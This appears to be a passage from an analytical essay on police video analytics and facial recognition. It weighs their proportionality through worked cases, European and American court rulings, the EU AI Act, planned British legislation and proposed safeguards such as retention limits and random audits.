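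North Tyneside compares faces on all 193 cameras with watchlists, and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of the cameras are in council housing blocks, so residents cannot avoid them when they go home. Preston says its only watchlist is on an indoor camera and covers people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the centre where residents go for help with welfare benefits. If Preston is right, facial recognition is active on many of its other cameras with no list to compare faces against. The council could start looking for people on those cameras by adding a file of photographs, without installing new equipment.

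Facial recognition, which the policing minister praises for catching criminals, is now also used against nuisance in stairwells. This does not prove function creep, because both councils gave anti-social behaviour as a purpose, and there is no sign that they promised not to use facial recognition and then used it. It is also hard for the public to find out which systems are in use. Three other councils told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not.

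More councils want to follow. Harlow planned to launch a network with facial recognition in time for its town show at the end of August. Hammersmith and Fulham, in London, announced a £3.2 million investment that includes live facial recognition at ten busy places, but the cameras were not yet running.

Large events can have the same effect. Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen (2025), in *Algorithmic Olympics*, describe the Games as testing grounds whose surveillance technology may remain as a "security legacy" and be put to new uses. France fits the pattern fairly well, since a trial that Parliament approved for the Olympics and similar events can now run at permanently exposed places until 2030. In Berlin, there is already political demand for further uses. At the hearing, Thorsten Weiß of the far-right AfD regretted that the law rules out biometric recognition, which he suggested could help find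 migrants hiding from deportation.

Falling costs remove another obstacle. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, estimated that analysing video with a multimodal model cost roughly 10 cents an hour, or about $876 a year for one camera running around the clock. Paying people $20 an hour to watch the same footage would cost $175,200. The new models also accept instructions in ordinary language, so a user can add a purpose by typing one sentence. Stanley's example is "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood".

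New uses can be good. If a system that detects people on the tracks could also detect a fire in the tunnel, it would be unreasonable not to use it for that. But each new purpose should have to pass all four steps again, in public, before anyone uses the system for it.

### A system that never makes mistakes

Better software would not settle the debate about video analytics, although much of that debate is about errors. If software detected every event on its list and never raised a false alert, nobody would have to fear an armed response because it mistook a packet of crisps for a weapon, and operators could safely leave their screens blank. The system would be suitable for almost any aim its owner chose.

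A perfectly accurate system would also detect every behaviour on a bad list. If the list included begging or handing out leaflets, greater accuracy would get more people in trouble for doing those things. The mistakes of today's software at least make such uses impractical. Accuracy is therefore a benefit only if the purpose is acceptable.

How long video is kept determines what police can do with the rest of the footage. On a square with 50,000 visits a day, a system that deletes video after 72 hours holds footage of about 150,000 visits at any time. One that keeps it for 30 days holds 1.5 million, enough to show who comes to the drug counselling service every week. The live alerts are identical in both cases. Deleting everything except confirmed incidents within an hour would prevent nearly all such tracking, but police would lose recordings of crimes that victims report the next day. That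 loss is one reason to decide on storage separately from live alerts.

Two hundred connected cameras can show where somebody came from, whom they met and where they slept, while a single camera shows only that they crossed a square. An authority that approves cameras one at a time may therefore never consider the intrusion that the network creates, even if each camera passes a proportionality test on its own. To do so, it would have to assess what all of its cameras can do together each time it adds one.

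### Worked case: people on railway tracks at night

Suppose a rail operator wants alerts when someone enters the tracks or a tunnel between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The software covers only this closed zone, not the platform, and does not identify anyone. If the operator dismisses an alert, the system deletes the clip within a day.

The aim of preventing deaths is specific enough to test. The French evidence on suitability is stronger for this application than for any other. Railways also have an advantage over most places because the controller can stop the trains. A radio call to the driver may come in time to save someone in front of a train, while a patrol ten minutes away would arrive too late.

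The obvious alternatives, fences and platform doors, collect no data and prevent the danger instead of reporting it, so they should come first where the operator can afford them. But they cannot close off every tunnel mouth and level crossing, and people climb fences. Staff could watch ordinary CCTV, but people are bad at watching empty tracks for hours. Video analytics is therefore plausibly necessary for the gaps that barriers leave.

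The benefits also outweigh the intrusion. Nearly everyone the software analyses is in serious danger or works for the railway. Passengers who stay on the platform lose no more privacy than they already do with the existing cameras. People who shelter in tunnels have the most to lose, but they also benefit most from a stopped train, provided that they get help and not just a fine.

This use is proportionate, but several facts could change that:

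- The operator could have fitted platform doors or a fence for a similar price.
- Nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a train.
- The zone covers part of the platform, so the software reports passengers who sit on the edge or wait too long.
- Managers start using the clips to check how long maintenance crews take for their breaks.

The last of these would change the system's purpose from saving lives to supervising staff, while the cameras, software and accuracy stayed the same.

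### Worked case: behaviour scoring on a busy square

Suppose a junction like Kottbusser Tor has 30 cameras, and software checks everyone who passes, day and night, for violent movements. Police keep the footage for up to a month.

Stopping assaults is a legitimate aim. If an alert brings a patrol before a fight turns into a serious assault, the benefit is large. The Hansaplatz results do not show that this happens, so permanent use fails the suitability test, at least for now. A short trial that counted the missed fights and timed the patrols' response could pass.

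Necessity is also doubtful. Police have already classified the square as a high-crime area, and the plan only works with a patrol close by. Those officers might see or hear many fights, and when the square is crowded, somebody will often call for help. The software could help most late at night, when there are few witnesses. That would support running the analysis only during some hours of the week.

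If the square has 50,000 visits a day and the software finds eleven relevant incidents in 90 days, as at Hansaplatz, it would analyse 4.5 million visits, or about 409,000 for each incident. That many brief, harmless scans might be tolerable if they detect a serious assault. The heavier burden falls on the people who spend their days there and on the services that try to reach them. Schrader said that social work organisations had written to him because they feared losing clients, and that staff worried about which of their own gestures might bring the police. Traders and tenants, who also know the square but have different things to gain and lose, had sent Spranger messages strongly supporting the plan.

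Round-the-clock behaviour scoring is disproportionate as it stands. Better software alone would not change that, because the system would still run at all hours and footage would still be kept for a month. The case would be stronger if police ran the system only on weekend nights, showed officers only the flagged scenes, deleted other footage quickly and published the system's errors for the groups most exposed to it. Police would also need evidence that the alerts bring help sooner.

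That evidence could justify the system even if most alerts were still false. At the Hansaplatz rate of 19 alerts a day, officers would check about 6,900 a year. If an independent review found that these checks got help to 30 people under serious attack whom nobody else had noticed, officers would have spent less than four hours looking at a screen for each case. If it found only two or three such people, the city would do better to pay for more officers on the square.

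## Court rulings, laws and safeguards

European judges ask whether a camera system interferes with a protected right, whether a clear enough law allows it, and whether it is proportionate. Police can lose because the law is unclear, even if the system helps them solve many crimes. American judges mostly ask whether the police have carried out a "search", and if not, the constitutional case usually ends there. Judges in either place seldom decide whether a system is worth having. The leading decision on live event detection is French. Elsewhere, lawyers have to infer how the law applies to software that detects fights, for example, from rulings on number-plate recognition, facial recognition, phone data and aerial surveillance.

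### The French decision of 2023

Opposition deputies challenged the Olympics law at the Conseil constitutionnel before it took effect. They objected that the trial would continue for six months after the Games, that the software could not detect some events without biometric data, and that nothing ruled out discrimination.

The Council agreed that the software greatly increases how much police can learn from camera pictures, although it does not change how cameras collect them. The law therefore had to include special privacy guarantees beyond permission to film. The Council found the law's guarantees sufficient. The law excluded events where only property was at risk. Each permit had to state its reasons, area and duration, and a judge could suspend it in urgent proceedings. The software could not identify anyone or link to other personal data.

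Under the law, a prefect "may" end a permit once the conditions for it are no longer met. The Council upheld the article only on condition that the prefect be required to do so immediately.

The Council did not assess whether the software worked, which nobody could have known in 2023. Before making the trial permanent, Parliament would have to weigh the software's effectiveness against its intrusion on privacy, and the Council could then review the law again. This approach is sensible if the trial ends, but Parliament has extended the trial to 2030, which postpones that weighing by years.

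### Germany: a scan without a match

Bavarian police used hidden devices to read the plates of passing cars and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. The system immediately deleted any plate that was not on a list, and an officer checked each match by eye. A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria sued. Germany's highest administrative court found no interference with his rights, because his plate was not on any list.

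The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) rejected that reasoning and the court's own position from 2008. The court held that police scan innocent drivers deliberately, because they have to check everyone to find the few they want. They therefore have a specific interest in every plate, and drivers can continue unhindered only because the records contain nothing against them. The judges voted five to two on this point.

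An interference can still be lawful. The court readily found that plate reading served legitimate aims and was suitable and necessary, but had more difficulty deciding whether it was proportionate. The interference was less serious because plates are public, the system deleted most data within seconds and most drivers suffered no consequences. However, the checks were secret and covered an unlimited number of people who had given no cause for them. The court concluded that police need specific, reviewable grounds for such checks, which must protect something of considerable weight, such as life, liberty or valuable property. It found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional, partly because officers did not have to document their reasons.

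The court distinguished plate readers from speed cameras, which monitor how people drive and record personal data only after a violation. Supporters of behaviour analysis can use this comparison because their software is designed to detect actions such as punches, not to find wanted people. This argument would be good for a system that discarded uneventful video within seconds, but it is much weaker in Berlin, where police may keep footage of everyone for up to a month.

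The court also accepted that police may check people without specific grounds if those people are doing something risky, such as driving. Walking along a railway track would plausibly qualify, but crossing Kottbusser Tor would not. Berlin would have to rely on another part of the ruling, which lets legislators define types of dangerous situation that justify checks.

A day after the court published its reasons, Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner demanded the immediate shutdown of a pilot that measured drivers' average speed between two points (LfD Niedersachsen, *Landesbeauftragte fordert*, 2019). The system returned after the ruling forced state politicians to pass a law explicitly authorising it.

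In February 2023 the same court ruled on software that combines police databases. It held that analysing data together can be a new interference with people's rights even if police collected each item lawfully, and struck down provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that set too low a threshold for such analysis. A German real-time crime centre would face the same objection.

### England: who, where and how many

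South Wales Police scanned faces in Cardiff and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a resident, challenged the practice and won in the Court of Appeal (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, 2020). The court held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". It also accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be.

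*Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable* (Tomlinson, 2020) calls this the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The force had also failed to carry out a proper data protection assessment, and it had breached its equality duty by never checking for itself whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The equality duty matters for event detection too, because it applies to British public bodies whatever kind of software they buy.

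Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, but the judges held that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because others experience it too. The German court took nearly the opposite view and gave the interference more weight because it affected many people. The choice between these approaches could decide a case about cameras on a square with 50,000 visits a day.

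The German approach seems better suited to mass monitoring, because harms such as people avoiding a square appear only when the police watch everyone there. But the English judges were right not to simply multiply the effect on each person by the number of people affected. That would make any large enough system unlawful, including one that only looks for smoke.

London's police won a similar case in April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice considered the force's 2024 policy on live facial recognition. Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, had been walking near London Bridge when the system matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

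Their claim, which did not depend on that mistake, was that the policy left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The judges disagreed. The policy allows three kinds of deployment: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security, and on specific intelligence about where a wanted person will be. It also sets rules for watchlists, requires senior authorisation, and makes officers assess the proportionality of each deployment, including any chilling effect on protest.

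Nobody asked the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the system's reach and effectiveness. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. By analogy, a policy for event detection would probably have to set out which events the software looks for, where it runs and who approves it, but a force could meet those conditions with software that rarely helps anyone.

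### Why American courts ask a different question

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have generally treated police monitoring as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search usually requires a warrant based on probable cause. If monitoring is not a search, the amendment does not require police to show that it works or that better lighting would not work as well.

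Courts weigh public benefit against intrusion in particular settings, such as roadside checkpoints. But no general proportionality test applies to every measure, so much depends on whether a measure counts as a search. Privacy claims are weaker in public places. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

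*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that idea. Investigators had obtained 127 days of one man's phone location records, containing 12,898 location points. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining a week or more of such records was a search. The records let police retrace all of a person's movements cheaply and long afterwards, and hardly anyone can avoid carrying a phone. But the Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Lower courts have had to decide whether a large searchable network is still a conventional tool.

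Baltimore police hired a company to fly camera planes over the city in 2020. The planes photographed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the company kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a single pixel. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), decided after the flights had ended, a federal appeals court ruled 8–7 that using the data was a search, because analysts could follow a pixel to a house or past a street camera and work out who it was. The dissenting judges replied that the planes could not follow anyone overnight, so they could not link one day's movements to the next.

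Police have mostly won the cases about fixed cameras. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court found that filming the outside of a man's home for about 18 months was not a search, although the judges were uneasy about where such reasoning might lead. Another appeals court split evenly on a similar case in 2022. The highest court in Massachusetts held in 2020 that using four number-plate readers on two bridges was not a search because they recorded too little, but that using a large enough network could be. In January 2026 a federal judge found that the roughly 170 readers in Norfolk, Virginia, did not capture enough of drivers' movements for their use to be a search.

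These rulings depend mostly on how much of a person's life police can reconstruct. Live analysis that stores nothing is therefore very unlikely to count as a search, however many people it covers, but an index of clothes, cars and faces that police keep for a long time might. An American city could probably run the Hansaplatz software without constitutional problems, even if 99% of its alerts were useless.

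### Can an alert alone justify a stop?

American police can briefly stop someone only if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. Courts have refused to define this standard as a percentage. An alert that is right nine times in ten might be enough to justify a stop, but one that is right once in 279 times, as in the 500-camera city described earlier, can hardly be enough.

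Drug dogs are the closest comparison to automated video alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify searching a car if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests, unless the defendant shows otherwise. The Court trusted such tests more than records from the street. Courts should not apply that preference to video analytics, because the events a system is meant to detect are usually much rarer on a street than in a test.

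In two US cases, courts questioned whether an automated alert alone could justify stopping a car. In 2009, a plate reader in San Francisco misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate. Officers looking for a stolen grey truck stopped her Lexus and held her at gunpoint. A federal appeals court treated an unconfirmed match as insufficient on its own and let a jury decide whether the officers had acted reasonably. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), another court doubted that a single gunshot-sensor alert could justify a stop, but upheld the stop because emergency calls and the car's position supported the alert.

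An anomaly score by itself gives an officer almost nothing to act on, because unusual behaviour is not in itself a crime. A human check can supply the missing facts. If an operator looks at the video and sees a man kicking someone on the ground, that footage justifies the stop, and the alert only helped the operator find it.

EU law forbids police to base a decision that seriously harms someone solely on automated processing, unless a law allows it with safeguards. The French and Berlin laws on video analytics contain similar rules for alerts. In a 2023 case about credit scores, under the EU's general data protection law, the Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision when the lender relied heavily on it. If judges applied the same reasoning to policing, an operator who approved every alert as a formality would not count as a safeguard.

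Such rules also need enforcement. Maryland does not allow police to establish probable cause with a facial recognition match alone. But The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in the United States had arrested people after a match without finding other evidence against them, often in violation of department policy.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their use. It bans a few uses, puts detailed duties on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. For police cameras in public places, it works roughly as follows:

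| Use | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition and other live biometric identification | Banned, except for certain searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats and suspects in listed serious crimes | February 2025 |
| Predicting that someone will offend, based only on profiling or personality | Banned | February 2025 |
| Identifying people by face in recorded footage | High-risk | December 2027 |
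| Inferring emotions or intentions from faces or body movement | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Detecting bags, fires, dense crowds or people on tracks | Usually not high-risk | No specific duties |
| Detecting fights or falls from skeletons | Unclear | December 2027, if high-risk |

Police can use one of the exceptions for live identification only if a national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves it beforehand. In an emergency, approval can follow within a day.

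The Act's definitions make fight detection hard to classify. "Emotion recognition" includes inferring a person's intentions from biometric data, and biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act does not require that the data could identify someone, so a skeleton may count. But the Act's introductory text excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements. Software that detects punches therefore probably falls outside the definition, while software described as recognising aggression or an intention to attack may fall within it, even if both analyse the same skeletons. This gives suppliers a reason to describe their products as detecting movements rather than intentions.

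Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, test accuracy and design for human oversight. Public bodies that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. None of these duties applies to a fight detector that is not classified as high-risk, although the German trials suggest that it needs them more than many products on the high-risk list.

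The duties for these high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. The bans on police uses in the table already apply. Until the high-risk duties apply, the main limits on behaviour analysis come from data protection law and national police laws.

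### Britain's planned framework

Britain has no single law on these tools. Residents of Croydon in south London, for example, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and detailed local documents to understand the rules for live facial recognition on their high street, according to the *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

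The ministry asked whether a new law should also cover two other kinds of tool. The first, which it called "inferential" technology, draws conclusions from how people move. For example, software can alert police when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide hotspot. The second is object recognition, such as searching hundreds of hours of footage for a particular jacket. Together, these categories would cover much of what video analytics does without identifying anyone.

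JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to define the tools it covers by what they do, including any that monitor people, classify them or infer information about them. This is the better approach, since a law limited to facial recognition would not cover software that retraces someone's movements by their clothes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, supports clearer rules but wants data protection law to remain central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026).

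In November 2026 the government announced plans for a new law. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it would cover the use of "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" by police and other public bodies, which would bring in councils like North Tyneside. A new independent body would replace several existing overseers. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), this body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a tool. Any technology that police use would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Police could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in the area.

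William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short on detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether each technology works, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He also wants Parliament to be able to add technologies later, saying that video analytics will radically change what ordinary cameras can do.

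As of 17 November, the government had not yet presented the bill to Parliament. The bill's wording will determine whether it covers fight detection from the start. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will examine whether police technology delivers its intended benefits. The courts have so far declined to examine this.

### American cities and states

Congress has not passed a law specifically on police video analytics, so most American rules are local. More than 20 cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, have ordinances that require elected councillors to approve surveillance technology. Before approval, the police typically have to publish a policy and an assessment of the technology's effects. Afterwards, they have to report on its use every year. These ordinances often define surveillance technology broadly enough to include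 software that analyses behaviour, which makes them more useful for regulating video analytics than a ban on facial recognition.

San Francisco adopted its ordinance in 2019, but voters weakened it in March 2024 by approving a measure that lets police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy. New York City requires its police to publish policies but not to get approval. The city's police inspector general found in 2022 that many of those policies were too general to show what the force did.

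US state laws in this area mainly cover facial recognition and number plate readers. Several states, including Maine and Montana, restrict police use of facial recognition. New Hampshire generally requires police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle, while Virginia allows 21 days. Very few state rules cover software that detects events, so a city without a local ordinance can often start using it without a vote.

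### Which safeguards work

A purpose limit is meant to prevent function creep, but it works only if someone outside the agency can detect a breach. France seems to have kept to its list of eight events during the Olympic trial, when an evaluation committee visited the control rooms. But French police had used BriefCam for eight years without proper authorisation until journalists found out. In New Orleans, officers received alerts from a private network despite the city's restrictions on facial recognition. A purpose limit therefore has to cover information that police receive from others as well as the systems they own.

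Short retention, which limits how far back police can retrace people's movements, is harder to evade. An outsider can verify it by searching the system for last week's video. New Hampshire's three-minute rule shows that a very short limit can work for live alerts. Retention rules should also cover copies and derived data. If a city deletes its video after three days but keeps a text index of everyone's clothes and direction of travel for a year, it can still track people almost as well.

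Bans on identification stop the software from naming a person on screen, but not from tracking that person by clothing and build. A ban is also weak if it relies only on a promise not to use a built-in function, like the one Dallas police have made about facial recognition. It is more reliable if the agency buys software without the function or if someone outside the police controls the setting.

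Agencies that publish error logs can no longer call a system reliable without evidence. RATP's public counts show how rarely its alerts mattered, while Mannheim's ministry could praise its software without giving any figures. A useful log would list technical and operational false positives separately, along with the hours of video staff reviewed for missed events. Without that review, an agency could improve its published figures by raising the alert threshold, even if the system then missed more events.

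A sunset clause requires legislators to vote again before a system can continue. France's clause did this, and Parliament extended the trial twice. Sunset clauses usefully guarantee a debate, but they do little to end a programme that a majority wants to keep.

Independent evaluation should inform that debate. The French committee produced the best public evidence on live video analytics, including figures that embarrassed the technology's supporters. Its findings had little visible effect on the outcome because the law did not define what results would count as failure. Legislators could set a test in advance, for instance by letting a trial lapse unless an outside review finds that alerts brought help sooner in at least 20 serious incidents that staff would otherwise have missed.

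Spot audits are a newer proposal. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a scheme by Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan, designed for streets with enough cameras to follow everyone continuously. Before any result leaves the system, the operator must declare which cameras and times it covers and what it is for. An independent body, the Recorder, checks the declaration against the rules and stores its decision in a record that is hard to alter. The Recorder cannot see the footage or results, so it would approve a request to find a missing child even if the operator really wanted to follow an ex-partner. Unannounced audits are meant to catch such lies by comparing the declaration with what the system released.

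Fujii argues that the expected penalty must exceed the expected gain from misuse. If auditors check 2% of requests at random and always recognise a false one, the penalty must be more than 50 times the gain. An operator's chance of being caught rises from 2% for one false request to 64% for 50 (1 − 0.98^50). Audits would therefore be better at stopping habitual misuse than a single act of curiosity, unless the penalty is severe.

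Audits can reveal data sharing that drivers would otherwise have little chance of discovering. Illinois restricts the sharing of number-plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 its secretary of state announced that an audit had found that the camera company Flock had given a federal border agency access to the state's data.

Fujii's full scheme is less convincing because someone who bypasses the system leaves no record, and the agency could gain influence over the Recorder. Fujii also acknowledges that if a city adopts discriminatory rules, the scheme may enforce them as written. In an earlier experiment, he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified 2,218 households. Residents gave positive opinions, but nobody measured whether they changed their behaviour. Fujii now considers that measurement necessary before concluding that people accept the cameras.

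Police could use the audits without building such a street. Each month an outside auditor could pick 100 searches at random from a real-time crime centre's log and ask to see the case behind each one.
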